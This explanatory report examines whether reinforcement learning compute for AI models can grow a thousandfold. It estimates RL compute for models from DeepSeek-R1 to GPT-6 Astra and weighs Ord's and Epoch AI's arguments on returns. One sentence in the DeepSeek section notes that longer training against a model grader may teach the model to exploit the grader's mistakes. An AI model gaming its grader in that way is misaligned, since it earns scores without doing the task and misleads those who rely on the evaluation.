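# Can reinforcement learning compute for AI models grow another thousandfold?

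## What reinforcement learning compute is and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning (RL) compute is the arithmetic used in one stage of building an AI model, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores for its attempts and is adjusted to score better. Until about September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, most developers of language models used roughly 100 times more compute on the first stage of training than on all later stages, including RL. This comparison comes from *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, money and data that go into AI. RL then became a main source of progress. Because it had used so little compute, developers could increase that amount tenfold several times with little effect on the total cost of a model. Another thousandfold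 increase would require enough chips, electricity and money, and developers would want it only if the extra training achieved enough to justify it.

### Two stages of training

A large language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. The model's input and output are made of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

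In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next token at every position in a very large body of text and other data. After each batch, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually followed slightly more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*.

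RL training comes after pre-training and needs no text to copy. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the weights change to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Before RL, many developers use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that RL on language models always starts from a pre-trained model, because one with random weights would almost never find a correct solution and so would get almost no reward to learn from.

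### One step of RL on a maths problem

Most of the growth since 2024 has been in RL with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose results a computer can check. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to follow a single step. One example question is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model writes out its reasoning and puts a final answer in a fixed place, such as a box. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The model produces 16 rollouts for the same question, and because it picks each token partly at random, some are right and others wrong. A short program compares each final answer with the known one and ignores the reasoning.

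Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and that a right attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, subtracts this average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, here about 0.43. This gives each right attempt a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, with a limit on how much one update can change the model. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even though generating the attempts still used the full amount of compute.

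Each step in DeepSeek's run covered 32 questions, or 512 rollouts, so the full 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million rollouts. During the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Programming problems can be graded in the same way, with a set of test cases instead of an answer key. Essays and other open-ended tasks cannot, so Guo and colleagues used a second model to grade them. They kept that phase short because longer training may teach the model to exploit the grader's mistakes.

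### Why rollouts resemble running a model

In pre-training the text already exists, so a chip can work on every position of a passage at once. A rollout has to be generated one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip must fetch the model's weights and a stored record of the text so far from memory, and it does little arithmetic with them. Memory speed therefore limits how fast rollouts can be generated, as *SortedRL* (2026) explains, just as it does when a company serves a finished model to its users. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to make rollouts more efficient, reports that RL systems even use the same generation software as those services.

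Unlike a service, which has to take requests as they arrive, a trainer has all the tasks for a step in advance and can sort them. But in the simplest set-up, no update can begin until the longest rollout has finished, so chips that finish early sit idle. Each update also changes the model, so the next step needs fresh rollouts.

Generation therefore takes up much of the time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that rollouts took 91% of RL time for a maths model and 84% for a coding model with a limit of 16,000 tokens per response, and more than 95% with limits of 32,000 or more. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on a workload with shorter answers, so the share depends heavily on response length.

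### Counting the arithmetic

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training, while a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Training totals are so large that researchers compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude.

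A training run's compute can be estimated from the number of parameters and tokens it uses. Running a model forward takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and working backward through it to calculate how the weights should change takes about 4 more. Pre-training therefore requires about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for any given token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In RL, the model must also generate each token before the update, which adds 2 FLOP per parameter and brings the total to 8. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this figure. From here on, RL compute means the compute used to generate rollouts and update weights in a model's final training run.

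Generation is a quarter of the arithmetic by this rule, but it can take nine-tenths of the time because the chips run far below full speed while generating. Its share of the arithmetic also varies. *Divergent Paths* (2026) puts generation at 89% of all FLOP in an experiment with agents, which are models that act over many turns. That count includes the model's processing of its growing context. The training procedure also discards every group of rollouts that all earned the same reward, so many generated tokens are never used to update the model.

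The rule's accuracy depends on its inputs, which developers seldom publish. When Epoch AI estimated the compute behind DeepSeek's reasoning run in early 2025, DeepSeek had not disclosed how many rollouts went into each step. Epoch AI assumed 1,024 questions with 64 attempts each, or 65,536 rollouts per step, as in DeepSeek's earlier work. It arrived at 6 × 10²³ FLOP and named this assumption as its largest source of uncertainty. Guo and colleagues later reported 512 rollouts per step. With Epoch AI's other assumptions unchanged, including an average rollout of 4,000 tokens, the total drops to about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the original estimate. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since rollouts grew longer late in the run, but outside estimates of RL compute can still be off by an order of magnitude or more.

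### From chips and days to FLOP

Another way to estimate the total starts from the hardware. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast, so about 1.5 of them make one H100-equivalent, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates the ratio from speeds on 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The ratio is the same at either precision for other chips that also double their speed at 8 bits.

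A training run's total compute is the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times each chip's peak speed, times utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves, and it is always below 100%. Epoch AI gives 30 to 40% as typical of large-scale training but warns that RL may differ. It estimates about 23% for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model from 2025, makes a convenient example. Its RL stage took 140,000 H100-hours, which is what 1,000 chips deliver in 140 hours, or just under six days. There are 504,000 seconds in 140 hours. At 30% utilisation the sum is

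1,000 × 504,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

At 10% utilisation, the same chips would have delivered 5 × 10²² FLOP over the same six days. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs (2025)* reports its experiments in chip-hours, which are closer to what a developer pays for. Shen and colleagues count FLOP, because chip-hours also depend on how well the software uses the hardware.

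Measuring a final training run in either unit leaves out the experiments that came before it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

### What a logarithmic curve implies

Charts of RL results usually show a test score against the logarithm of compute, so that each equal distance along the horizontal axis stands for an equal multiple. The points often fall close to a straight line. Shen and colleagues, who trained small models to solve chess puzzles, write the line as

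R = R₀ + B · log₁₀(C / C₀),

where R is the score after C FLOP of RL, R₀ is the score at some reference amount C₀, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase.

If B is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model that scores 50% after 10²⁴ FLOP reaches 60% at 10²⁵ and 70% at 10²⁶. The first ten-point gain takes an extra 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the second takes ten times as much. Each equal gain requires multiplying total compute by the same factor. If B were 5 points, a ten-point gain would require a hundredfold increase in compute instead of a tenfold one.

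A straight line would eventually pass 100%, the maximum score on a test, so many researchers instead fit an S-shaped curve, which rises, straightens and then levels off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the two forms nearly indistinguishable over the range of compute to which they were fitted. Their predictions diverge only outside that range, and a thousandfold increase in compute would be far outside it.

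OpenAI used about 100 times more pre-training compute for each step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, a millionfold increase over the three steps. GPT-5 broke the pattern because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. People came to speak of "a GPT generation" as a unit of progress, but the factor of 100 measures the increase in compute rather than how much the models improved. A GPT-sized gain means an improvement like those between the earlier models, and RL may need a different multiple of compute to produce it. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates that it would take roughly a million times more RL compute.

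### Three separate questions

Arguments about the future of RL often conflate three questions. The first is whether RL compute can grow a thousandfold, which depends on chip factories, power supplies, budgets and how long a developer will let a run go on. The second is how much that growth would improve models, which depends on how steeply performance rises with compute, where it levels off and whether there are enough good tasks to train on. The third is whether AI progress depends on that growth. It may not, if better methods, stronger pre-trained models or more inference compute (the compute that a finished model uses each time it answers) can produce the same gains.

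Whether RL compute can keep growing and whether models will keep improving are separate questions. Ord argues that further RL scaling costs too much for what it yields, and concludes that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Even if he is right about the costs, that conclusion may not follow. Epoch AI also expected growth in RL compute to slow, to about fourfold a year, once RL took up a large part of all training compute. But it added that better data and algorithms might account for most of the gains so far, in which case models could keep improving quickly.

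"Another thousandfold" also means little without a starting date. Ord calculates that when RL costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pre-training. Once RL and pre-training cost the same, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. A thousand times Nvidia's 2025 run would be 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than the largest RL runs in late 2026, which are assumed here to use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The starting point in this report is late 2026, so a thousandfold increase means a single run of about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

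## How much compute reinforcement learning uses now

Leading developers disclose little about how much compute their RL runs use, so the figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest runs of late 2026 is an inference. It combines an outside estimate of the total compute used for one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with an assumption that RL accounts for about half of that total. Earlier models provide some evidence of how reasonable that assumption is and how quickly RL reached this scale.

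### The first reasoning models

In May 2025 Epoch AI gathered the few details that developers had released about RL compute in reasoning models. The smallest case was Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. Microsoft reported 90 RL steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. Epoch AI read an average response length of roughly 10,000 tokens off a graph, for a total of about 460 million tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute for pre-training. Including the compute for generating the tokens raises the figure only to about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

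Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used far more reinforcement learning compute, about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP based on the chip-hours given earlier. This was less than 1% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used to pre-train the model Nvidia started from. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1 used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to generate about 2 trillion tokens, at a cost of around $1 million. That would be 20% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute, but the share falls to about 0.2% with the smaller number of rollouts that DeepSeek later reported.

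All three models did well on reasoning tests, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. But a high score is poor evidence of a large RL run. Microsoft and Nvidia first trained their models to imitate worked solutions, many of them written by stronger reasoning models (o3-mini for Microsoft, DeepSeek-R1 for Nvidia), so the models had less left to learn from RL. OpenAI had no stronger public model to imitate when it trained o1 and o3, so its RL runs may have needed much more compute.

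OpenAI gave only a ratio for o1 and o3. When it announced o3, it showed a chart of scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination against training compute, in which the final o3 used ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not explain what kind of compute the chart measured. Epoch AI concluded that it was almost certainly RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If that had been all the compute used to train it, the model could hardly have attempted the questions.

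In a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was spending little on RL and that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." He added that companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Epoch AI, which quotes the essay, could not tell whether the smaller sums described real models. It converted the larger sums into FLOP using DeepSeek-V3, whose 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training cost about $6 million at cloud prices. At that rate, $1 million buys 5 × 10²³ FLOP and $200 million buys 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the total compute of the largest training runs at the time.

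Epoch AI used these figures to forecast when growth in RL compute would slow. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1, with ten times the RL compute. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would match the total compute of the largest training runs by about 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year.

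### RL catches up with pre-training

Only two months later, in July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI released Grok 4 and said that it had closed the gap. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes an RL run "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips, that used more than ten times the compute of any earlier RL run at the company. A chart at the launch showed equal amounts of compute for RL and pre-training. xAI also wrote that it had made training six times more compute-efficient and had collected tasks with checkable answers in many fields besides mathematics and programming.

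xAI did not publish Grok 4's RL compute in FLOP, but the hardware sets an upper limit. Grok 4 came out 142 days after Grok 3. If all 200,000 chips had run at the H100's peak speed throughout that time, they would have delivered about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3's training used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, most of it presumably for pre-training. To match that total with RL in 142 days, xAI would have needed about 19% utilisation of the cluster, which is possible but high for RL. At 10% utilisation, the run would have used 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4's RL compute was therefore probably a few times 10²⁶ FLOP, unless xAI was comparing chip-hours rather than FLOP.

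Other statements from the launch are harder to reconcile with this. According to R&D World, Musk said that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", with a tenfold increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A hundred times that is 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than the cluster could have delivered between the two releases even at full speed. If RL used as much compute as pre-training, Grok 4's total would have been about twice Grok 3's. The second tenfold increase makes sense only as a comparison of RL runs.

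Jimmy Ba, one of xAI's founders, said at the same event that Grok 4 had ten times more RL compute than any rival. He could not have known his competitors' exact figures, but his claim is consistent with what is known about OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-5 probably used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, whose total Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If both judgements are right, GPT-5's RL compute was below that figure, and therefore at most about a quarter of Grok 4's.

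OpenAI had enough chips for a larger RL run. Epoch AI attributes the decision not to do one to a shortage of time, training tasks and compute for experiments, since each larger run required a good deal of testing first. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors, and Anthropic's models had been better at programming. A developer with enough chips for a much larger RL run did not necessarily know how to use one yet.

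Smaller companies that build on other developers' models can reach a high RL share more easily, because the base model took comparatively little compute to pre-train. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built Composer 1.5 on the same pre-trained model as Composer 1 but with 20 times as much RL. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model. Post-training can include steps other than RL, but Cursor attributes the improvement to RL and says that coding ability kept rising as it scaled RL up.

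The share was higher still for Composer 2.5, released on 18 May 2026 (handyai, *Model Drop*, 2026). Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer* states that 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL", almost six times as much as Moonshot had used. The 85% is an upper limit for RL because it includes Cursor's earlier continued pre-training on a large body of code, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes.

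Cursor's own training made up 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute, but the run was not large by the standards of OpenAI or xAI. The base model, Kimi K2.5, uses 32 billion parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 15 to 30 trillion tokens, one to two times as many as DeepSeek-V3, pre-training took roughly 3 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor's own training would then be 1.6 to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, perhaps a tenth of the RL run for Grok 4. Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute of Composer 2.5.

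### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest compute estimate of any model. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, puts it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is close to the 10²⁷ FLOP that GPT-5 would have needed for pre-training alone if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern of growth, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

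OpenAI has confirmed the scale of the hardware used to train GPT-6 Astra but not the total compute. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips and declined to discuss the model's size or architecture. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that the chips were at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified them as Grace Blackwell systems and said another 400,000 chips would follow.

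The estimate is consistent with this hardware. A Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 of them deliver

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 = 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second,

and would need about 145 days to reach 9.4 × 10²⁶. With 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast, they could finish in half the time. Both durations are plausible for a model that OpenAI released in September. The agreement is only weak confirmation, however, because Epoch AI may have started from the same chip count.

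The margin of error could be large. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that the totals cover pre-training and later training together and that Epoch AI grades its confidence in each entry. The 90% interval extends in either direction by a factor of 3 for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one, which might rest on a leak or the size of a data centre, and 31 for a "speculative" one. If Astra's estimate is graded "likely", the true total could be from about 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Other companies may also have trained larger models. About half of the 1,102 notable models in the database have no compute figure, and many are among the newest and most capable.

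The share of Astra's compute that went to RL is even less certain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists RL, along with pre-training and alignment, among the "big bets" behind the model, but does not give the share of compute each received. Brockman said much of the compute went into safety and alignment. Some of that work may have been RL, since developers often use RL to teach a model how to behave. OpenAI also used other models to help supervise the training, but their compute would not count as RL compute as defined here, even if they ran on the same chips.

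The run's dates make it quite possible that RL used well under half of the compute, though they don't rule out a larger share. According to *GPT 6*, an unofficial online tracker, training began around January 2026, pre-training ended around July, and RL was still going on in late August. If OpenAI used the same chips throughout and kept the two stages separate, RL had about two months out of eight, or a quarter of the chip time. Its share of the arithmetic would have been smaller if utilisation was lower than in pre-training. But OpenAI may have added chips during the year, or could have begun RL on an unfinished version of the model while pre-training continued, and either would raise RL's share.

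### Whether growth in RL compute slowed as forecast

Epoch AI was right that the early pace could not last. Had RL compute kept growing tenfold every four months, it would have increased 10,000-fold in the 16 months between the forecast and Astra's release. The result would fit within Astra's estimated total compute only if the largest RL run of May 2025 had used less than 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia's run for Llama-Nemotron Ultra had used more than that, and Epoch AI thought o3 probably had too.

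The new growth rate is harder to establish. Grok 4's RL run in July 2025 used between 2.5 and 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if xAI's description is accurate. Even if all of Astra's compute went to RL, the largest known RL run grew no more than fourfold in the following 14 months. If half of it went to RL, the increase was less than twofold. RL compute at the frontier has therefore probably grown more slowly than the forecast of fourfold a year.

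Growth in total training compute slowed as well. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database rose from 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 in February 2025 to 9.4 × 10²⁶ for Astra, only doubling in about a year and a half. Errors in either estimate could change this rate considerably. Training compute for notable models has grown an average of 4.3-fold a year since 2010. So RL compute does seem to have started growing at about the same rate as total training compute, but at a time when the largest runs were growing unusually slowly.

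RL compute at OpenAI alone may have grown much faster, because the company started further behind. If o1 used as much RL compute as Epoch AI originally estimated for DeepSeek-R1, then o3, which used ten times as much as o1, used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If half of Astra's compute was RL, the increase from o3 to Astra was almost eightyfold in 17 months, or about twentyfold a year. That is far above the forecast rate but far below the thousandfold a year implied by the step from o1 to o3. The o3 figure is unreliable, because the DeepSeek-R1 estimate was probably too high and o1 was a different model from R1.

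### Why early growth cost so little

RL compute has already grown about a thousandfold in under two years. Half of Astra's total compute is nearly 800 times Epoch AI's original figure for DeepSeek-R1, and a far larger multiple of the corrected figure.

Let *s* be the share of a training run's cost that goes to RL, and suppose that a developer multiplies RL by *k* without changing pre-training. The new total cost, as a multiple of the old one, is

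(1 − s) + s × k.

When RL makes up 1% of the training cost, as was typical in 2024, the tenfold increase in Ord's example raises the total by only 9%. Epoch AI's round figures for GPT-4.5 are $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. If all of the post-training was RL, a tenfold increase would raise the total from $202 million to $220 million. With the same 1% share, a thousandfold increase in RL compute would make the total about 11 times as large (0.99 + 10 = 10.99).

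When *s* is 50%, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5, as Ord found, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by 0.5 + 500 = 500.5. Pre-training is then so small next to RL that the growth of RL is clearly visible in the total. Total compute doubles once RL has grown 3 times, compared with 101 times when *s* is 1%.

The same formula explains why Epoch AI expected the two growth rates to converge. If a developer's training budget grows fourfold in a year and all the new money goes to RL, the developer can increase RL about 300-fold if it started at 1% of the budget, but only sevenfold if it started at 50%. In the second case, another year of the same budget growth would increase RL by a further factor of about 4.4, and the yearly factor would approach 4 in later years. A company could also cut pre-training, but once RL takes half the budget, even eliminating pre-training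 would at most double the money available for RL.

These calculations treat every FLOP as equally expensive, but low utilisation during generation can make RL's share of the cost larger than its share of the FLOP. Suppose RL accounts for half of the FLOP but runs at 10% utilisation, while pre-training runs at 30%. RL then takes three times as many chip-hours as pre-training and accounts for 75% of the cost. A thousandfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total cost by about 750, rather than the 500 expected if every FLOP cost the same.

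### The thousandfold run

The rest of this report uses about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as its starting point, assuming that RL accounted for half of GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A thousand times the starting point is 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. OpenAI has not confirmed the share. The assumption is based on xAI's report that it used equal amounts of RL and pre-training compute in 2025, and on Cursor's use of an even higher proportion of RL for its own models. The tracker's dates for Astra suggest a lower share, while Cursor's 85% shows that a much higher one is at least technically possible.

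| RL share of Astra's compute | RL compute now (FLOP) | After a thousandfold increase (FLOP) | New total, as a multiple of Astra's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9.4 × 10²⁵ | 9.4 × 10²⁸ | 101 |
| 50% (assumed) | 4.7 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁹ | 501 |
| 90% | 8.5 × 10²⁶ | 8.5 × 10²⁹ | 900 |

The figures in the last column apply if pre-training compute stays at its present level. If developers also increased pre-training compute a thousandfold, the total in every row would be 9.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times Astra's total.

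A share of 10% would make the thousandfold run about five times smaller than assumed, and a share of 90% would make it almost twice as large. An error in Astra's total could matter more, since a tenfold error in either direction would move the run to 5 × 10²⁸ or 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. At fourfold growth per year, each tenfold increase in the size of the run takes about 20 months, and the full thousandfold increase takes five years.

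## How much more reinforcement learning a GPT-sized gain would need

Whether a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP is worth attempting depends on how much it would improve a model. One way to estimate this is to work out how much RL compute has to grow to have the same effect as a given increase in pre-training compute. In the best-known estimate, from October 2025, Ord calculated that a GPT-sized gain, which used to take 100 times more pre-training compute, would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in RL compute would produce half a GPT-sized gain.

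Ord had no data that compared RL with pre-training directly, so he compared each with inference compute. Results from OpenAI's models suggested that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference to produce the same gain. Older research suggested that 1,000 times more inference is worth about 100 times more training. Ord's educated guess was therefore that RL would need six orders of magnitude more compute, or a million times more, to match that gain.

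### The two o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1, includes two charts that plot accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) against the logarithm of compute. One varies RL compute and the other inference compute. As Ord reads them, 100 times more inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raises it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore adds about 30 points for inference and 16.5 points for RL.

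Ord concludes that RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to go from 20% to 80%, which is a fair reading of the chart. The RL chart covers only the middle of the range, where an S-shaped curve is steepest. On a standard logistic curve, going from 33% to 66% takes almost exactly half as many orders of magnitude as going from 20% to 80%, and the full climb takes about 11,000-fold growth. A straight line gives a smaller figure of about 4,300-fold, or 3.6 orders of magnitude at 16.5 points each, because it assumes the steep middle slope holds for all 60 points.

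Ord found the same inference slope in other tests. Scores rose from 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in inference compute for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another set of AIME problems, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. He notes that some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly. For RL he had only OpenAI's curves, because other developers keep theirs confidential.

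*How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI's February 2026 reply to Ord, objects that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, that the charts have few points, and that slopes often depend on details outsiders cannot see. OpenAI later published a version of the charts with relative compute marked on the axes, which partly answers the first objection. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, revised in November 2025, uses that version to confirm that both charts span a factor of 100, but the small number of points remains a problem.

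Epoch AI's more important objection is that a better algorithm can make the curve steeper. In experiments it cites, a newer RL recipe had more than twice the slope of group relative policy optimisation, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. If OpenAI could double its own slope, RL's slope would match inference's, and going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000 times. However, the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which algorithm produced the o1 curve, so it may already have been better than DeepSeek's.

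There are other reasons to expect some improvement since 2024. RL was then so small a part of training costs that OpenAI had little reason to use it efficiently, and Epoch AI thinks developers have since built better and more varied training tasks. Even so, Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, extra inference often costs less than extra RL.

### Whether later models fit the pattern

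OpenAI's chart from the o3 launch extends the RL curve. On another version of AIME, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. This is close to the slope on the o1 chart, but it is not a fully independent check, because the first three orders of magnitude are o1's own training and only the last comes from o3.

Ord also compared how many tokens the models use. o3 reached the same scores as o1 with about a third of the tokens. Since o3 had ten times the RL compute, a tenfold increase in RL compute had about the same effect as a threefold increase in inference compute. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

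Ord says that the GPT-5 result would fit the pattern if OpenAI had again increased RL compute tenfold, but OpenAI has not published the figure. If the increase was only threefold, tripling RL compute helped as much as tripling inference compute, and the exchange rate was twice as good as Ord's. If it was a hundredfold, the rate was half as good. Some of the improvement could also have come from a better pre-trained model or better training data, so the comparison of GPT-5 with o3 is only weak evidence about the rate.

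Comparing models at equal scores has another limitation, which a commenter raised when Ord posted his essay on a forum. The commenter argued that the purpose of RL is to make a model capable of things an earlier model could not do with any amount of inference. GPT-5 with a very large thinking budget is much better than GPT-4 with the same budget, and a comparison in tokens cannot measure a gain on tasks the older model never solves.

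Ord agreed that RL lets a model make good use of longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one case he studied. He thinks most of the benefit of RL comes from this. But to get this benefit, a developer must pay for the longer reasoning every time someone uses the model, as well as for the RL. The commenter accepted the point about longer reasoning but still expected the next thousandfold increase in RL to bring at least as much benefit as the last.

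This disagreement is partly about whether to credit improvements to RL or to inference. If RL makes a model able to reason 30 times longer, the credit could go to RL, which made the longer reasoning possible, or to inference, which has to be paid for. Ord's token comparisons credit inference, which makes RL look weaker. That is the right choice for estimating the cost of using a model, though the price of a given level of ability has been falling quickly. It is less suitable for estimating the most a model could do.

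### What Jones measured

Ord converts inference into training using the rule that 1,000 times more inference is worth about 100 times more training, and cites two sources for it. In the older one, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. AlphaZero is an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move.

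Jones then varied the size of the search from 1 to 512 positions and measured how well the models played. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute made up for about a 15-fold reduction in search. A hundredfold increase in training is therefore equivalent to about 225 times more inference (15 × 15), not 1,000. The largest search was 512 times the smallest, so Jones did not test a thousandfold exchange.

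Epoch AI repeated and extended the Hex experiments in 2023. *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Ord's other source, reports that the amount of inference needed to replace training depended on how good the player was. Weak players needed about 40 times more inference to make up for a tenfold cut in training, while strong players needed about 13 times more to make up for a 40-fold cut. At these rates, making up for a hundredfold cut would take about 1,600 times more inference for weak players and 24 times more for strong ones. Close to perfect play, neither kind of compute could replace the other.

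A difference that matters more than these numbers is that AlphaZero, unlike a language model, has no pre-training. It starts with random weights and learns entirely from the results of its own games, which is a form of RL. Jones therefore measured an exchange between RL and inference, and found that ten times more RL was worth 15 times more inference, compared with Ord's figure of three times for o1 and o3. Jones's result comes from a small game with exact rules, so it doesn't show that RL on language models is that efficient. It also has no bearing on how much next-token prediction is worth, which Ord needed to know.

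The evidence from language models is more relevant. Epoch AI estimated that AlphaCode, a programming model from DeepMind, could make up for ten times less training by generating about 30 times more attempts and selecting among them. At that rate, making up for 100 times less training would take about 1,000 times more inference, which is Ord's figure. It is also the top of the range of 100 to 1,000 times that Epoch AI gave for tasks that involve reasoning in steps. Epoch AI did not expect more inference to make up for less training on tasks that require specific factual knowledge.

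These estimates predate reasoning models, but a more recent analysis gives similar results. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14 (1.2 orders), almost the same as Jones's factor of 15.

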